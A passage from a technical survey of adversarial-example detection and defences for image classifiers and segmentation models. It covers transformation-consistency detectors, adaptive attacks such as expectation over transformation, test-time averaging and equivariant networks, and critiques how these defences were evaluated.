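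Liu and colleagues obtained weaker results with the same type of attack on a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. By shifting images one to nine pixels, they detected 67% to 78% of the FGSM images and wrongly flagged 7% to 12% of the clean ones. They used larger perturbations and compared one shifted copy at a time, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show the effect of the number of classes. Mekala and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier. They did not test an attack that also tried to keep the probability stable across the 60 copies.

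### Training a detector on the transformed outputs

All the detectors so far apply a fixed rule to the classifier's outputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) had earlier trained a small neural network to find the rule. They combined nine shifts of up to two pixels with five rotation angles to make 45 versions of each image. The classifier produces ten logits for each version, and the detector takes all 450 logits as input.

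This approach can work even when the outputs for a clean image vary between its transformed versions. The CIFAR-10 detector used rotations of up to 50 degrees, which also disturb the predictions on clean images, but it could learn what a normal disturbance looks like. It detected nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner attacks that were not designed to evade it. Detectors trained on attacks with a small margin also detected attacks with a larger one.

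But the training data has to include attacked images, and a neural network can itself be attacked. Bahat and colleagues chose a fixed formula partly for this reason, citing Carlini and Wagner's finding that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective of the detectors they broke. Tian and colleagues chose the transformations at random to counter attackers with full knowledge, and reported a detection rate of around 70%. Random choice alone gives limited protection, because an attacker can average the gradient over many possible choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

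*AdvJudge*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a network on less information. It calculates the KL divergence for each of nine transformations and gives the nine numbers to a network with four hidden layers. Five transformations are spatial: a shift, flip, rotation, shear and change of scale. The other four alter pixel values, for example by smoothing or reducing the number of colour levels, as in the earlier feature squeezing method.

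Combining transformations helped because different transformations missed different attacks. Rotating the image by 30 degrees detected 78% to 79% of BIM images, compared with 41% for the horizontal flip, but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean images. Changing the scale by 10% detected every Carlini-Wagner image but at most 17% of BIM images. *AdvJudge* reached an AUROC of 0.97 on a mixture of the three attacks, while the best single transformation, a smoothing filter, reached 0.90.

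Bahat and colleagues, by contrast, gained little from averaging or taking the maximum over several transformations. They tested only the Carlini-Wagner attack, which a single flip already detected well, so there was little room for improvement. *AdvJudge* also learned how to weigh the nine scores by training on examples of the same three attacks used to test it. Its result is therefore limited evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks, and Liu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

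### Comparing copies in a self-supervised model

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more recent detector, BEYOND, which uses a second model to check an ordinary classifier's predictions. The second model has already learned to produce similar features for different altered copies of the same image. It learned this through a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a network without class labels.

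BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of the image and applies two tests. The first counts how many copies get the same label from the self-supervised model as the original got from the classifier. The second counts how many copies have features similar to the original's, measured by cosine similarity. If either count is too low, BEYOND rejects the image. Setting the thresholds requires only clean images, and He and colleagues choose thresholds that allow 5% false alarms. The alterations include colour changes as well as rotations, so BEYOND is not a purely spatial check.

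On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.993 against PGD and 0.992 against AutoAttack when both attacks targeted only the classifier. The best competing detector that had not been trained on these attacks scored 0.826 and 0.820. In an earlier preprint version, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported detection rates of 83% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 90% on ImageNet, depending on the attack, with 5% false alarms and a perturbation bound of 8/255.

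The ImageNet figures may be lower partly because the second model is less accurate. It classified 68.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the main classifier. The two models must therefore often disagree on clean images, and the threshold has to be loose enough to allow for that disagreement while keeping false alarms at 5%.

An attack aimed at one network does not always fool another, so the label test might work even without transformations. The preprint addresses this with an attack on both the classifier and the self-supervised model's labels. BEYOND still achieved an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Adding the similarity test to the attacker's objective, with equal weight, reduced the AUROC to 0.885. The attack averages its objective over the altered copies, as EOT does.

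He et al. argue that, to pass both tests, an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of all the copies but a small one to keep the features similar, so the gradients of the two objectives should cancel out. Their derivation has a gap because it compares the features of the altered copies with those of the clean image, whereas BEYOND compares them with those of the attacked image and has no access to the clean one. If a perturbation moves the features of the attacked image and its copies in the same direction by the same amount, they remain similar however far they move.

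The measurements in the preprint do not strongly support the argument either. At one step size, the two gradients had opposite signs at 49% to 56% of positions, depending on the size of the perturbation. Unrelated gradients would have opposite signs about half the time, so these figures suggest that the two objectives are mostly independent.

The strongest test in the preprint uses Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed for detectors. It adjusts each step so that progress against either the classifier or the detector does not undo progress against the other. He and colleagues measured robust accuracy, which here takes both the classifier and the detector into account. With 5% false alarms, BEYOND scored 88.4% for perturbations of up to 0.01 but only 13.8% for those of up to 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 bound. The four rival detectors all scored 0% at the larger bound. BEYOND therefore raised the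 size of the perturbation an attacker needed, but mostly failed at the usual bound.

Replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one increased the robust accuracy under the adaptive attack at 8/255 to 94.5%. That figure is probably too high, because in another experiment in the preprint, four adversarially trained classifiers combined with BEYOND reached only 81.3% to 84.4% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a standard one. If the settings were otherwise comparable, the adaptive attack missed perturbations that AutoAttack found, and a stronger attack would lower the 94.5%.

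### Natural errors raise the score too

A classifier's mistakes on unattacked images also tend to increase the divergence. An unusual or ambiguous image often lies near the boundary between two classes, where a flip or slight zoom can change the predicted class. Bahat and colleagues treat this as an advantage and present their method as a general error detector. It may be right to reject an unreliable prediction whatever the cause.

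The divergence is usually smaller for natural errors than for attacks, because a flip leaves an ambiguous animal just as ambiguous but can disrupt an adversarial perturbation. An ambiguous animal might receive (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) in one view and (0.38, 0.47, 0.15) in the other. The top class changes, but the divergence at a temperature of 1 is only about 0.01 nats. An attacked image might receive (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), while its flipped copy receives (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), which restores the correct class and gives a divergence of about 2.7 nats.

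The divergence detected natural errors on ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.852, hardly better than the 0.842 from thresholding the highest class probability. Much of what the divergence detects in natural errors may therefore be low confidence.

A detector meant to flag only attacks can raise false alarms on clean images that the classifier mislabels. Tian and colleagues trained their detectors only on correctly classified clean images and successful attacks. This makes the effect of an attack easier to study, but it leaves out the clean images most likely to resemble one. False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every attack.

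To detect natural errors alone, Bahat and colleagues trained a small network on the logits from several transformed copies of each image, which raised the AUROC on ImageNet to 0.875. A trained detector is less risky here because natural errors do not adapt to it. They considered running the two detectors in sequence, with the flip test first to remove attacks, but warned that an attacker could target the trained network and make it reject images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

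## Detecting attacks on segmentation models

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed a consistency check for segmentation models. They knew of no earlier detector or defence for such models.

### Comparing overlapping patches

The detector cuts two overlapping square patches from the image, segments each one separately, and compares the labels in the region they share. This tests whether segmentation commutes with cropping, that is, whether

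F(crop(x)) = crop(F(x)).

If cropping an image before segmentation gives the same map as cropping afterwards, the segmentations of two patches must agree wherever the patches overlap. Real models meet this condition only approximately, because a pixel near the edge of a patch loses part of its surroundings.

Each patch is 512 by 512 pixels. The detector places the first at random and shifts the second by 32 to 64 pixels along each axis, so the overlap covers 77% to 88% of each patch. Most pixels in the overlap keep nearly all their surroundings, and only a strip along the edges changes. Xiao and colleagues attribute their results to this change in context, but the random shift is also rarely a multiple of the network's stride, so the pixels' alignment with the stride changes too.

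The detector measures agreement with mIoU, treating one patch's labels as the prediction and the other's as the truth. Suppose the overlap has eight pixels. Both patches label four pixels road and two car. One pixel is road in the first patch and car in the second, and the last is the reverse. Six pixels are road in at least one patch, and four are road in both, so the IoU for road is 4/6, or 0.667. For car it is 2/4, or 0.5, and the mean is 0.583. The labels match on 75% of the pixels, but mIoU is lower because each mismatched pixel counts against both classes.

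The detector repeats this for K random pairs and averages the results:

c(x) = (1/K) Σₖ mIoU(Oₖ, Oₖ′),

where Oₖ and Oₖ′ are the two labellings of the k-th overlap. It raises an alarm if c(x) falls below a threshold. For Cityscapes, Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest value they measured on a set of clean images. That gives no false alarms on those images, but not on new ones. If 500 clean images set the threshold, the next clean image has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring lower than all of them. For BDD100K, a second driving dataset, they chose a threshold that passes at least 95% of clean images.

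They also mapped the disagreement pixel by pixel. For each pixel, they segmented many random patches containing it, counted how often it received each label, and calculated the entropy of those counts. The entropy is 0 if every patch gives the same label and 0.69 if the patches split evenly between two labels. On clean images, the high-entropy pixels lay along object boundaries, where labels are hardest to predict. Attacked images had higher entropy overall.

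### Results against standard and adaptive attacks

Xiao and colleagues tested two segmentation networks, a dilated residual network (DRN) and a deep layer aggregation network (DLA), with two targeted attacks. Dense adversary generation (DAG) repeatedly pushes pixels towards the attacker's chosen label if they do not yet have it. Houdini optimises a substitute loss that reflects the score used for the task. The target segmentation maps included the outline of Hello Kitty, a single class covering the whole image and, for BDD100K, a real street without cars.

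On Cityscapes, a single pair of patches detected the Houdini attacks with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. With five or more pairs, the AUROC was 1.00 for both attacks. Choosing the patch size at random between 384 and 512 pixels gave similar results.

For comparison, they also tested a detector that compares the map for the original image with the map for a copy with Gaussian blur. They describe this detector as based on image scale, although the blur doesn't change the image's size. It worked about as well as the patch test, but only when the attacker didn't know about it. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC on BDD100K across both networks, both attacks and two target maps.

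| Detector | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blur, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.46–0.91 |
| Blur, standard deviation 3 | 1.00 | 0.01–0.89 |
| Blur, standard deviation 5 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.84 |
| Patches, 1 pair | 0.95–1.00 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Patches, 5 pairs | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Patches, 10 pairs | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Patches, 50 pairs | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

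The blur detector also fell to 0 in some Cityscapes settings, meaning that every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one. A defender could also flag images that look too consistent, but an attacker could then aim for an ordinary level of consistency.

Blurring is easy to attack because it is a fixed weighted average, so the attacker can add it to the network as an extra layer and compute gradients through it. In the patch test, the detector draws patches at random, so the attacker can't predict which ones it will compare. On a full-size Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the first patch has over 650,000 possible positions, and there are over 600 million possible pairs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this randomness explains why their adaptive attack failed.

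### Limits of the adaptive test

The attack is easier than the number of pairs suggests, because neighbouring patches contain almost the same pixels. An attacker only needs a perturbation that works on most pairs. The adaptive attack of Xiao and colleagues is a version of EOT. At each step, it draws K new patches, the same number as the detector, and pushes the model's predictions for the whole image and for each patch towards the matching part of the false map.

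The attack ran for at most about 300 steps, roughly three times the average for a standard attack. The perturbation's root mean square was capped at 0.06 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 15 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is generous, since a perturbation within the common bound of 8/255 has a root mean square of at most 8 levels. Xiao and colleagues note that larger perturbations are very visible. The attack may therefore have failed more because of how it searched than because of the cap.

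The DAG version has two weaknesses. It drops each pixel from the objective as soon as the pixel has the chosen label, so it does not build up a margin that might carry over to unseen patches. It also stops when the perturbation reaches the cap, whereas PGD would project the perturbation back and keep improving it.

Some results suggest that the search was weak, because a well-optimised adaptive attack should not be easier to detect than the standard one. When the patch size varied, detection with a single pair on the Cityscapes DRN had an AUROC of 0.91 against standard DAG attacks with the single-class target, and 0.97 against the adaptive version.

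The lowest AUROC for 50 pairs in the table is 0.93, for Houdini attacks on the DLA network with the cartoon cat as the target. The AUROC was 0.95 with one pair, so sampling more patches may have helped the attacker more than the detector. But when the patch size varied, the AUROC in the same setting rose from 0.90 with one pair to 1.00 with 50. The results are too few and too uneven to show what a larger attack would achieve.

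The choice of targets matters more. To make a model segment a street scene as a cartoon cat, an attack must override the evidence for roads, buildings and cars across the whole image, and do so consistently in every patch. A real attacker might only want to hide a pedestrian, which would leave most of the map correct and give the patch test much less to detect.

For example, a pedestrian in the middle of a full-size Cityscapes image falls within the overlap for about a third of random pairs. Suppose ten classes appear there and the attack lowers the IoU for pedestrians from 0.8 to 0.2. The mIoU for each of those pairs falls by 0.06, and the average over all pairs falls by about 0.02, which could easily be within the normal variation between clean images. If the pedestrian disappears from one of the two maps, the class may not count, because Xiao and colleagues average over classes that appear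 in both. If it disappears from both, the maps agree and the check can't detect the attack.

Later work also gives reason to distrust attacks from this period. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) attacked well-known robust segmentation models again and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier tests had reported. Different models were often vulnerable to different attacks, so the paper recommends testing with a diverse set of strong attacks. It evaluated robust models rather than detectors, but testing a detector with two attacks of a few hundred steps would also fall short of that standard.

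### Detecting attacks from uncertainty

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, did not compare their detector with the patch test, which they considered an unsuitable baseline because Xiao and colleagues had tested it only on attacks with a fixed target map and because it runs the network many times. The computation is modest for small K, however, since five pairs contain about 1.25 times as many pixels as a full-size Cityscapes image. Fifty pairs contain 12.5 times as many.

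Their own detector needs only the output of one run. For each pixel, it calculates the entropy of the class probabilities,

E = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

which is 0 when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. It also calculates how far the top probability falls short of 1 and how close the second class comes to the first. Averaging these three values over the image, and adding the average probability of each class, gives 22 numbers for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. A simple classifier then labels the image as clean or attacked. One version learns only from clean images, while another also learns from a single type of attack that the test does not include.

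Uncertainty and disagreement are different signals. A model might label a pixel as road with 99% probability in one patch and as car with 99% probability in another, so the entropy is low in both but the patches disagree. It might also give road a probability of 55% in both, so the entropy is high but the labels agree. A detector that uses only one of these signals can therefore miss attacks that the other would catch.

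Maag and Fischer tested a type of narrow attack missing from the 2018 experiments, which removes people from the segmentation map and leaves the rest unchanged. Their detector classified up to 96.89% of images correctly, even though only about 15% of the pixels had wrong labels. This is encouraging, but the attack could change each pixel by up to 25 levels, about three times the common bound of 8. The 96.89% also depends on choosing the best of 40 thresholds for the test images, and a defender would not know the best threshold in advance.

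Untargeted iterative attacks were harder to detect despite doing more damage. They often reduced the segmentation map to a few large regions that the model labelled confidently, so the average entropy could be lower than on clean images. A detector that flags only high entropy would miss these attacks.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks, including two transformers. With the best threshold, detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across attacks and networks. Detection was weaker on the transformers, where the attacks usually changed fewer pixels. Training the detectors on examples of one attack clearly helped on the transformers, but detectors trained only on clean images did better on one of the convolutional networks.

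In both papers, the attacker knows the segmentation model but not the detector, so neither paper tests an adaptive attack. Average entropy is a smooth function of the model's outputs, so an attacker who knew about it could add it directly to the attack objective. The patch test has at least been tested against a limited adaptive attack.

### Other kinds of agreement

A detector can also compare different outputs for the same image. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that predicts a segmentation map and a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene. The edge of a car should appear in the photograph and in both maps. The detector scores how well the edges match in each pair of these three images and raises an alarm if at least two of the three scores fall below their thresholds.

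Klingner and colleagues report detecting up to 100% of attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate, depending on the strength of the perturbation. They also designed an attack on the detector that raises the errors in both outputs while keeping the edges consistent. They argue that this attack is hard to optimise, because a change that aligns the image with the current outputs also changes the next outputs. The method needs a network that predicts depth, and they trained theirs to make the edges agree more closely on clean images.

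Comparing the outputs of two segmentation networks might also detect attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on one segmentation network rarely fooled another, even when the two differed only in their starting weights, whereas attacks on classifiers did transfer between networks with the same architecture. A second segmentation network would therefore probably disagree with the first about an attacked street scene, unless the attacker had targeted both.

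Agreement can provide a guarantee for one type of attack, the adversarial patch, which changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes, for example with a printed sticker. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) hide one strip of the image at a time, fill it in with an image-completion model, and segment each result. A pixel passes only if it has the same label in the original segmentation map and in all the others.

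The strips are arranged so that at least one covers the sticker completely, wherever it is. For a sticker 10 pixels wide, strips 20 pixels wide that start every 11 pixels are enough. The version with the sticker hidden is the same as it would have been without the attack. If a pixel passes on the clean image, that version gives it the clean label. If the pixel also passes on the attacked image, the original map must agree with that version, so the sticker has not changed the label.

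This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, as long as the sticker is no larger than the defender assumed. Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixels on average for stickers covering 1% of the image on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. The method raises a false alarm wherever the versions of a clean image disagree. The guarantee does not cover faint perturbations spread across the whole image, because no strip can hide them.

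Later work on detection has not always used stronger tests. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes a detector for robots but evaluates it only on single-step FGSM attacks and reports neither an AUROC nor a false-alarm rate.

### What an alarm means

Natural corruptions can also trigger an alarm. The variance score in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* detected most of them reliably on Cityscapes, but its results on PASCAL VOC varied more. The AUROC there was 0.98 for three kinds of random noise, 0.75 for JPEG compression and 0.60 for changes in brightness. The paper presents the score as an estimate of the model's error, so a low AUROC for brightness may be reasonable if those changes hardly affect the predicted labels.

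On COCO, the AUROC was 0.98 for all 15 corruptions, which is suspiciously uniform. A rival detector based on predicting rotations also scored 0.92 to 0.95 on all of them, though it scored only 0.37 to 0.55 on PASCAL VOC. The clean and corrupted COCO images may have differed in some way besides the corruption, such as how the software resized or saved them.

The paper also tested whether the score could recognise images from a different dataset. Its invariance baseline compares the copies without undoing the transformation.

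| Model trained on | Images from | Equivariance | Invariance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes | PASCAL VOC | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Cityscapes | COCO | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| COCO | Cityscapes | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| COCO | PASCAL VOC | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Undoing the transformation did not always help. The PASCAL VOC model recognised street scenes far better with the invariance score, but that score did very badly on some corruptions. For images blurred as if by frosted glass, its AUROC on PASCAL VOC was 0.21, compared with 0.95 for equivariance. The blurred images must usually have scored as more consistent than the clean ones, perhaps because blurring removes detail that would otherwise differ between the copies.

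The score also depends on more than how unfamiliar an image is. The COCO model separated PASCAL VOC images from COCO images almost perfectly, even though both datasets contain everyday photographs, but it barely did better than chance at separating street scenes from COCO images. A model can label an unfamiliar image consistently, for instance if large areas of road and sky look much the same at every scale.

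An alarm therefore means that the model's labels differ unusually much between views of the image. It does not identify the cause or show which labels are wrong, and an error that appears in every view may not trigger an alarm. A driving system could first respond to any alarm in the same way, such as by slowing down or relying on other sensors. The cause matters more for repair, because a small change to the pixels may cancel an adversarial perturbation but cannot restore a pedestrian hidden by fog.

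## Making a model consistent by averaging, by choice of view or by architecture

A defender can also use transformed copies of an image to produce a prediction instead of flagging an attack. The defender can make the output consistent without optimising the image by averaging the outputs over the copies, choosing one standard view before predicting, or building the symmetry into the network's layers.

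### Averaging over a group

Averaging undoes each transformation on its output and takes the mean:

A(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹(F(g(x))), summed over every g in G.

Here G is a finite group of transformations with |G| members. A group contains the identity, which leaves the image unchanged, and the inverse of each member, and applying two members in a row gives a member of the group. The identity and the horizontal flip form a group of two, and the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four.

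However inconsistent F is, A is exactly equivariant under every member h of G. To prove it, apply A to the transformed image h(x):

A(h(x)) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹(F(g(h(x)))).

Write k for the combined transformation gh, which applies h and then g. As g runs through the group, k also takes every value in the group exactly once. Since g = kh⁻¹, its inverse is g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, so

A(h(x)) = (1/|G|) Σ h(k⁻¹(F(k(x)))) = h(A(x)).

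The last step holds because h only moves output values around, so averaging the maps before or after applying h gives the same result. Applying h⁻¹ to both sides gives the definition of equivariance.

The proof fails if the transformations do not form a group. Suppose the average covers an image and a copy rotated by 10 degrees. If the input is first rotated by 10 degrees, the average covers rotations of 10 and 20 degrees instead of 0 and 10, so the two results need not match. The 36 rotations in steps of 10 degrees form a group in theory, but interpolation and cropped corners break the group structure in practice.

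In the two-pixel example, the attacked image gave −0.4 in one view and 4.4 in the other. Their mean is 2, which is correct and equals the clean output, because the perturbation's effects of −2.4 and +2.4 cancel. The averaged model is

A(x) = ((3x₁ − x₂) + (3x₂ − x₁))/2 = x₁ + x₂.

An attacker who knows this has to lower both pixels of the clean image (1, 1) by just over 1, whereas a change of just over 0.5 was enough to fool the original model.

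Averaging does not always recover the correct class. In the earlier example of an attacked image with probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and a flipped copy with (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), the mean is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the wrong class still has the highest probability, by a narrow margin. The flip detector would easily reject this image, but the averaged output does not show that the two predictions disagreed.

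### Random transformations

A defence that needs less computation applies one random transformation and runs the classifier once. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each ImageNet image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then padded it with zeros to 331 pixels, placing the image at random within the frame. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The classifiers needed no retraining, and of the clean images they had labelled correctly without the defence, they still labelled 97.3% to 99.3% correctly with it.

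Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. One did not know about the defence, one optimised the perturbation for a single fixed pattern, and one optimised it for 21 fixed patterns together. The table gives the accuracy of one defended classifier, Inception-v3. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary, and the FGSM attack changed each pixel by up to 10 levels.

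| Attack | Unaware attacker | 1 pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| FGSM | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |

The two attacks that look for small perturbations stop just past the class boundary. They reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0% but hardly affected the defended one until the attacker used several patterns. The cruder single-step attack transferred better to the defended classifier.

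The drop from one pattern to 21 suggested that attacking more patterns might weaken the defence further, but Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. They entered a version of the defence in a contest at NIPS 2017 and came second among 107 teams. This version used an adversarially trained network, flipped images at random and averaged the predictions over 30 patterns, so it was partly an averaging defence.

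### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the attacker does not need to process every pattern. EOT, which optimises the average result over the defence's random choices, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation and E is the average over all its possible values. At each step, the attacker draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves the image along their mean. New draws at the next step keep the perturbation from fitting only a fixed set, which is what Athalye and colleagues think happened with the 21 patterns.

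In the two-pixel model, if the defender flips the image half the time, the attacker's gradient is (3, −1) on some draws and (−1, 3) on others, so steps based on single draws partly cancel. The mean gradient is (1, 1), so an attacker who averages over draws lowers both pixels.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random runs. With changes of at most 8 levels per pixel, every targeted attack succeeded, and the accuracy of Inception-v3 fell to 0.0%. EOT also defeated another defence, which randomly cropped and rescaled images.

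In the two-pixel model, no perturbation within the original bound of 0.6 fools both views, so averaging gives real protection. On ImageNet, perturbations that work for nearly all patterns fit within an ordinary bound, and choosing a pattern at random only made them harder to find. Athalye and colleagues obtained the 0.0% for the random transformation alone, without the adversarially trained network used in the contest version.

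### Fixed ensembles

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, removed the randomness by averaging the classifier's scores over the original image and a fixed set of flipped and slightly shifted copies, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through the whole defence. They then attacked the averaged classifier itself with AutoAttack.

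| Classifier | Bound | Accuracy without averaging | Accuracy with averaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2/255 | 16.18% | 29.81% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 2/255 | 0.72% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest robust model | 8/255 | 63.29% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 16/255 | 4.23% | 6.44% |

The gain for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is large, but the bound on the attack is only a quarter of the usual one. Pérez and colleagues chose it because the usual bound reduces undefended models to about 0% accuracy. Across seven robust CIFAR-10 models, averaging added 2.04 percentage points. Even these gains may be slightly too high, because they come from the best set of transformations for each model.

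Most of the benefit came from the flip. For one robust CIFAR-10 model, adding only the flipped copy raised accuracy under attack by 1.70 points, and adding only shifted copies raised it by 0.23 to 0.52. The best ensemble used eight versions of the image, which raised accuracy by 2.38 points and required eight times the computation.

Pérez and colleagues also checked whether their attack had failed to find good perturbations. More steps and larger bounds lowered the accuracy, which reached 0.01% at a bound of 64/255. Gradient-based attacks also did better than the one gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues recommend checks of this kind because defences that block gradients often fail them.

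Averaging helped only when the network had trained on the same transformations. Adding a blurred copy lowered accuracy under attack by 2.9 to 7.4 points for a network that had not trained on blurred images. Adding shifted copies lowered it by 1.6 to 7.3 points for a network trained without shifted images. The proof guarantees that the average is consistent over a group, but not that the network handles every transformation in the group well. An average over quarter turns would be exactly equivariant on street scenes, yet three of its four outputs would come from orientations the network was not trained on.

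Averaging over flipped and shifted copies of an image also improved randomised smoothing. This defence classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and computes an L2 distance within which no attack can change the majority label. On CIFAR-10, the averaging increased the mean guaranteed distance by about 10% at the highest noise level that Pérez and colleagues tested.

### Choosing a standard view

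A model can also be made consistent by converting each image to a standard view before the model processes it. The software generates every transformed copy of the image, scores each one, and gives only the highest-scoring copy to the model. If the transformations form a group, an image and any of its transformed versions produce the same set of copies, so the software chooses the same copy for both unless two copies tie for the highest score. For segmentation, the software then undoes the chosen copy's transformation on the predicted map so that the map lines up with the input image.

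Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this type, FoCal, in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. FoCal searches a set of transformed images for the most typical view, the one that large pretrained models rate as most likely. They applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and SAM, which outlines objects, without retraining either model. They report better results under two- and three-dimensional rotations, changes of contrast and lighting, and changes from day to night. These gains are not evidence that FoCal resists attacks, because the tests changed viewing conditions and did not use adversarial perturbations.

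Choosing one view probably gives less protection than averaging, because an attacker has to fool only the chosen view and can also try to influence the choice. Suppose the software always puts the darker of the two pixels first. The model then receives (0.4, 1.6) for both the attacked image and its flipped copy, and outputs −0.4 each time, which is consistent but wrong. Putting the brighter pixel first gives 4.4, which is correct, so the result depends entirely on an ordering rule unrelated to the correct answer. Choosing the most typical view might work better if perturbations make the fooled view look less typical, but an attacker could include the typicality score in the attack's objective.

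### Equivariant layers

A network can be equivariant by design. A rotation-equivariant convolution applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and keeps all four maps. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates each map and shifts the four maps cyclically by one place. Later layers share weights to preserve this pattern, and the classifier combines the four maps so that their order doesn't matter.

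Striding can still break the symmetry. In a row of eight values, a stride of 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. Reversing the row moves those values to positions 7, 5, 3 and 1, which the stride skips. Taking the maximum of each neighbouring pair avoids this, because the same values stay paired after the reversal.

These networks seem a natural defence against spatial attacks, which rotate or shift the image instead of adding a faint pattern. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks and that training on transformed images helps relatively little. Robustness improved significantly when they trained against the worst transformations and combined predictions over transformed copies. They also found that gradient-based attacks do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so evaluations have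 to search for it in other ways.

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo compared ordinary and equivariant networks under rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. On CIFAR-10, rotations fooled the ordinary network in 77.9% of attempts and the equivariant one in 52.1%. For rotations and shifts together, the rates were 88.4% and 70.1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites the finding that rotation-equivariant networks resist geometric attacks better.

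The CIFAR-10 figures are somewhat suspect. Small shifts alone fooled the ordinary network in 88.8% of attempts. With ten classes, that is close to the 90% error rate of a classifier that gives every image the same label. Dumont and colleagues also report that birds were the only class that resisted the attacks. This would happen if the network labelled almost every transformed image as a bird, though they conclude that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. The success rate was also barely correlated with the angle of rotation (0.07). A fault in how the software prepared the transformed images could explain all three observations.

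Results on other datasets were mixed. On handwritten digits, one equivariant design reduced the success rate of combined attacks from 6.2% to 3.4%, while another raised it to 20.5%. On ImageNet, an equivariant network lowered that rate from 6.8% to 5.7% but was slightly more vulnerable to shifts alone. The evidence supports a modest benefit for some designs.

### Do equivariant layers resist pixel-level attacks?

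Dumont and colleagues found no significant added robustness to ordinary adversarial perturbations, since FGSM and DeepFool fooled almost all their networks completely. But DeepFool has no fixed limit on perturbation size and nearly always succeeds, so comparing networks would require knowing how large the perturbations had to be to fool each one.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, published in October 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its theoretical argument is about the margin, the predicted class's logit minus another class's. If the margin is m and its gradient has length at most L near the image, no perturbation shorter than m/L can close the gap. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, this gradient has the same length for an image and all its transformed copies if the network is equivariant.

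That makes the copies equally robust, but not necessarily very robust. The model F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.99 is exactly invariant under the flip, and its gradient is the same everywhere. Yet its output for (1, 1) is only 0.01, so lowering each pixel by 0.006 makes the output negative and changes the answer.

Another theorem in the paper compares small changes to an image that follow the symmetry with small changes that do not. Continuous rotation allows small changes that follow the symmetry, because turning an image by a tiny angle changes it only slightly. The paper's rotation-equivariant networks use only quarter turns, with no small steps between them, so the theorem does not guarantee them any protection against small perturbations.

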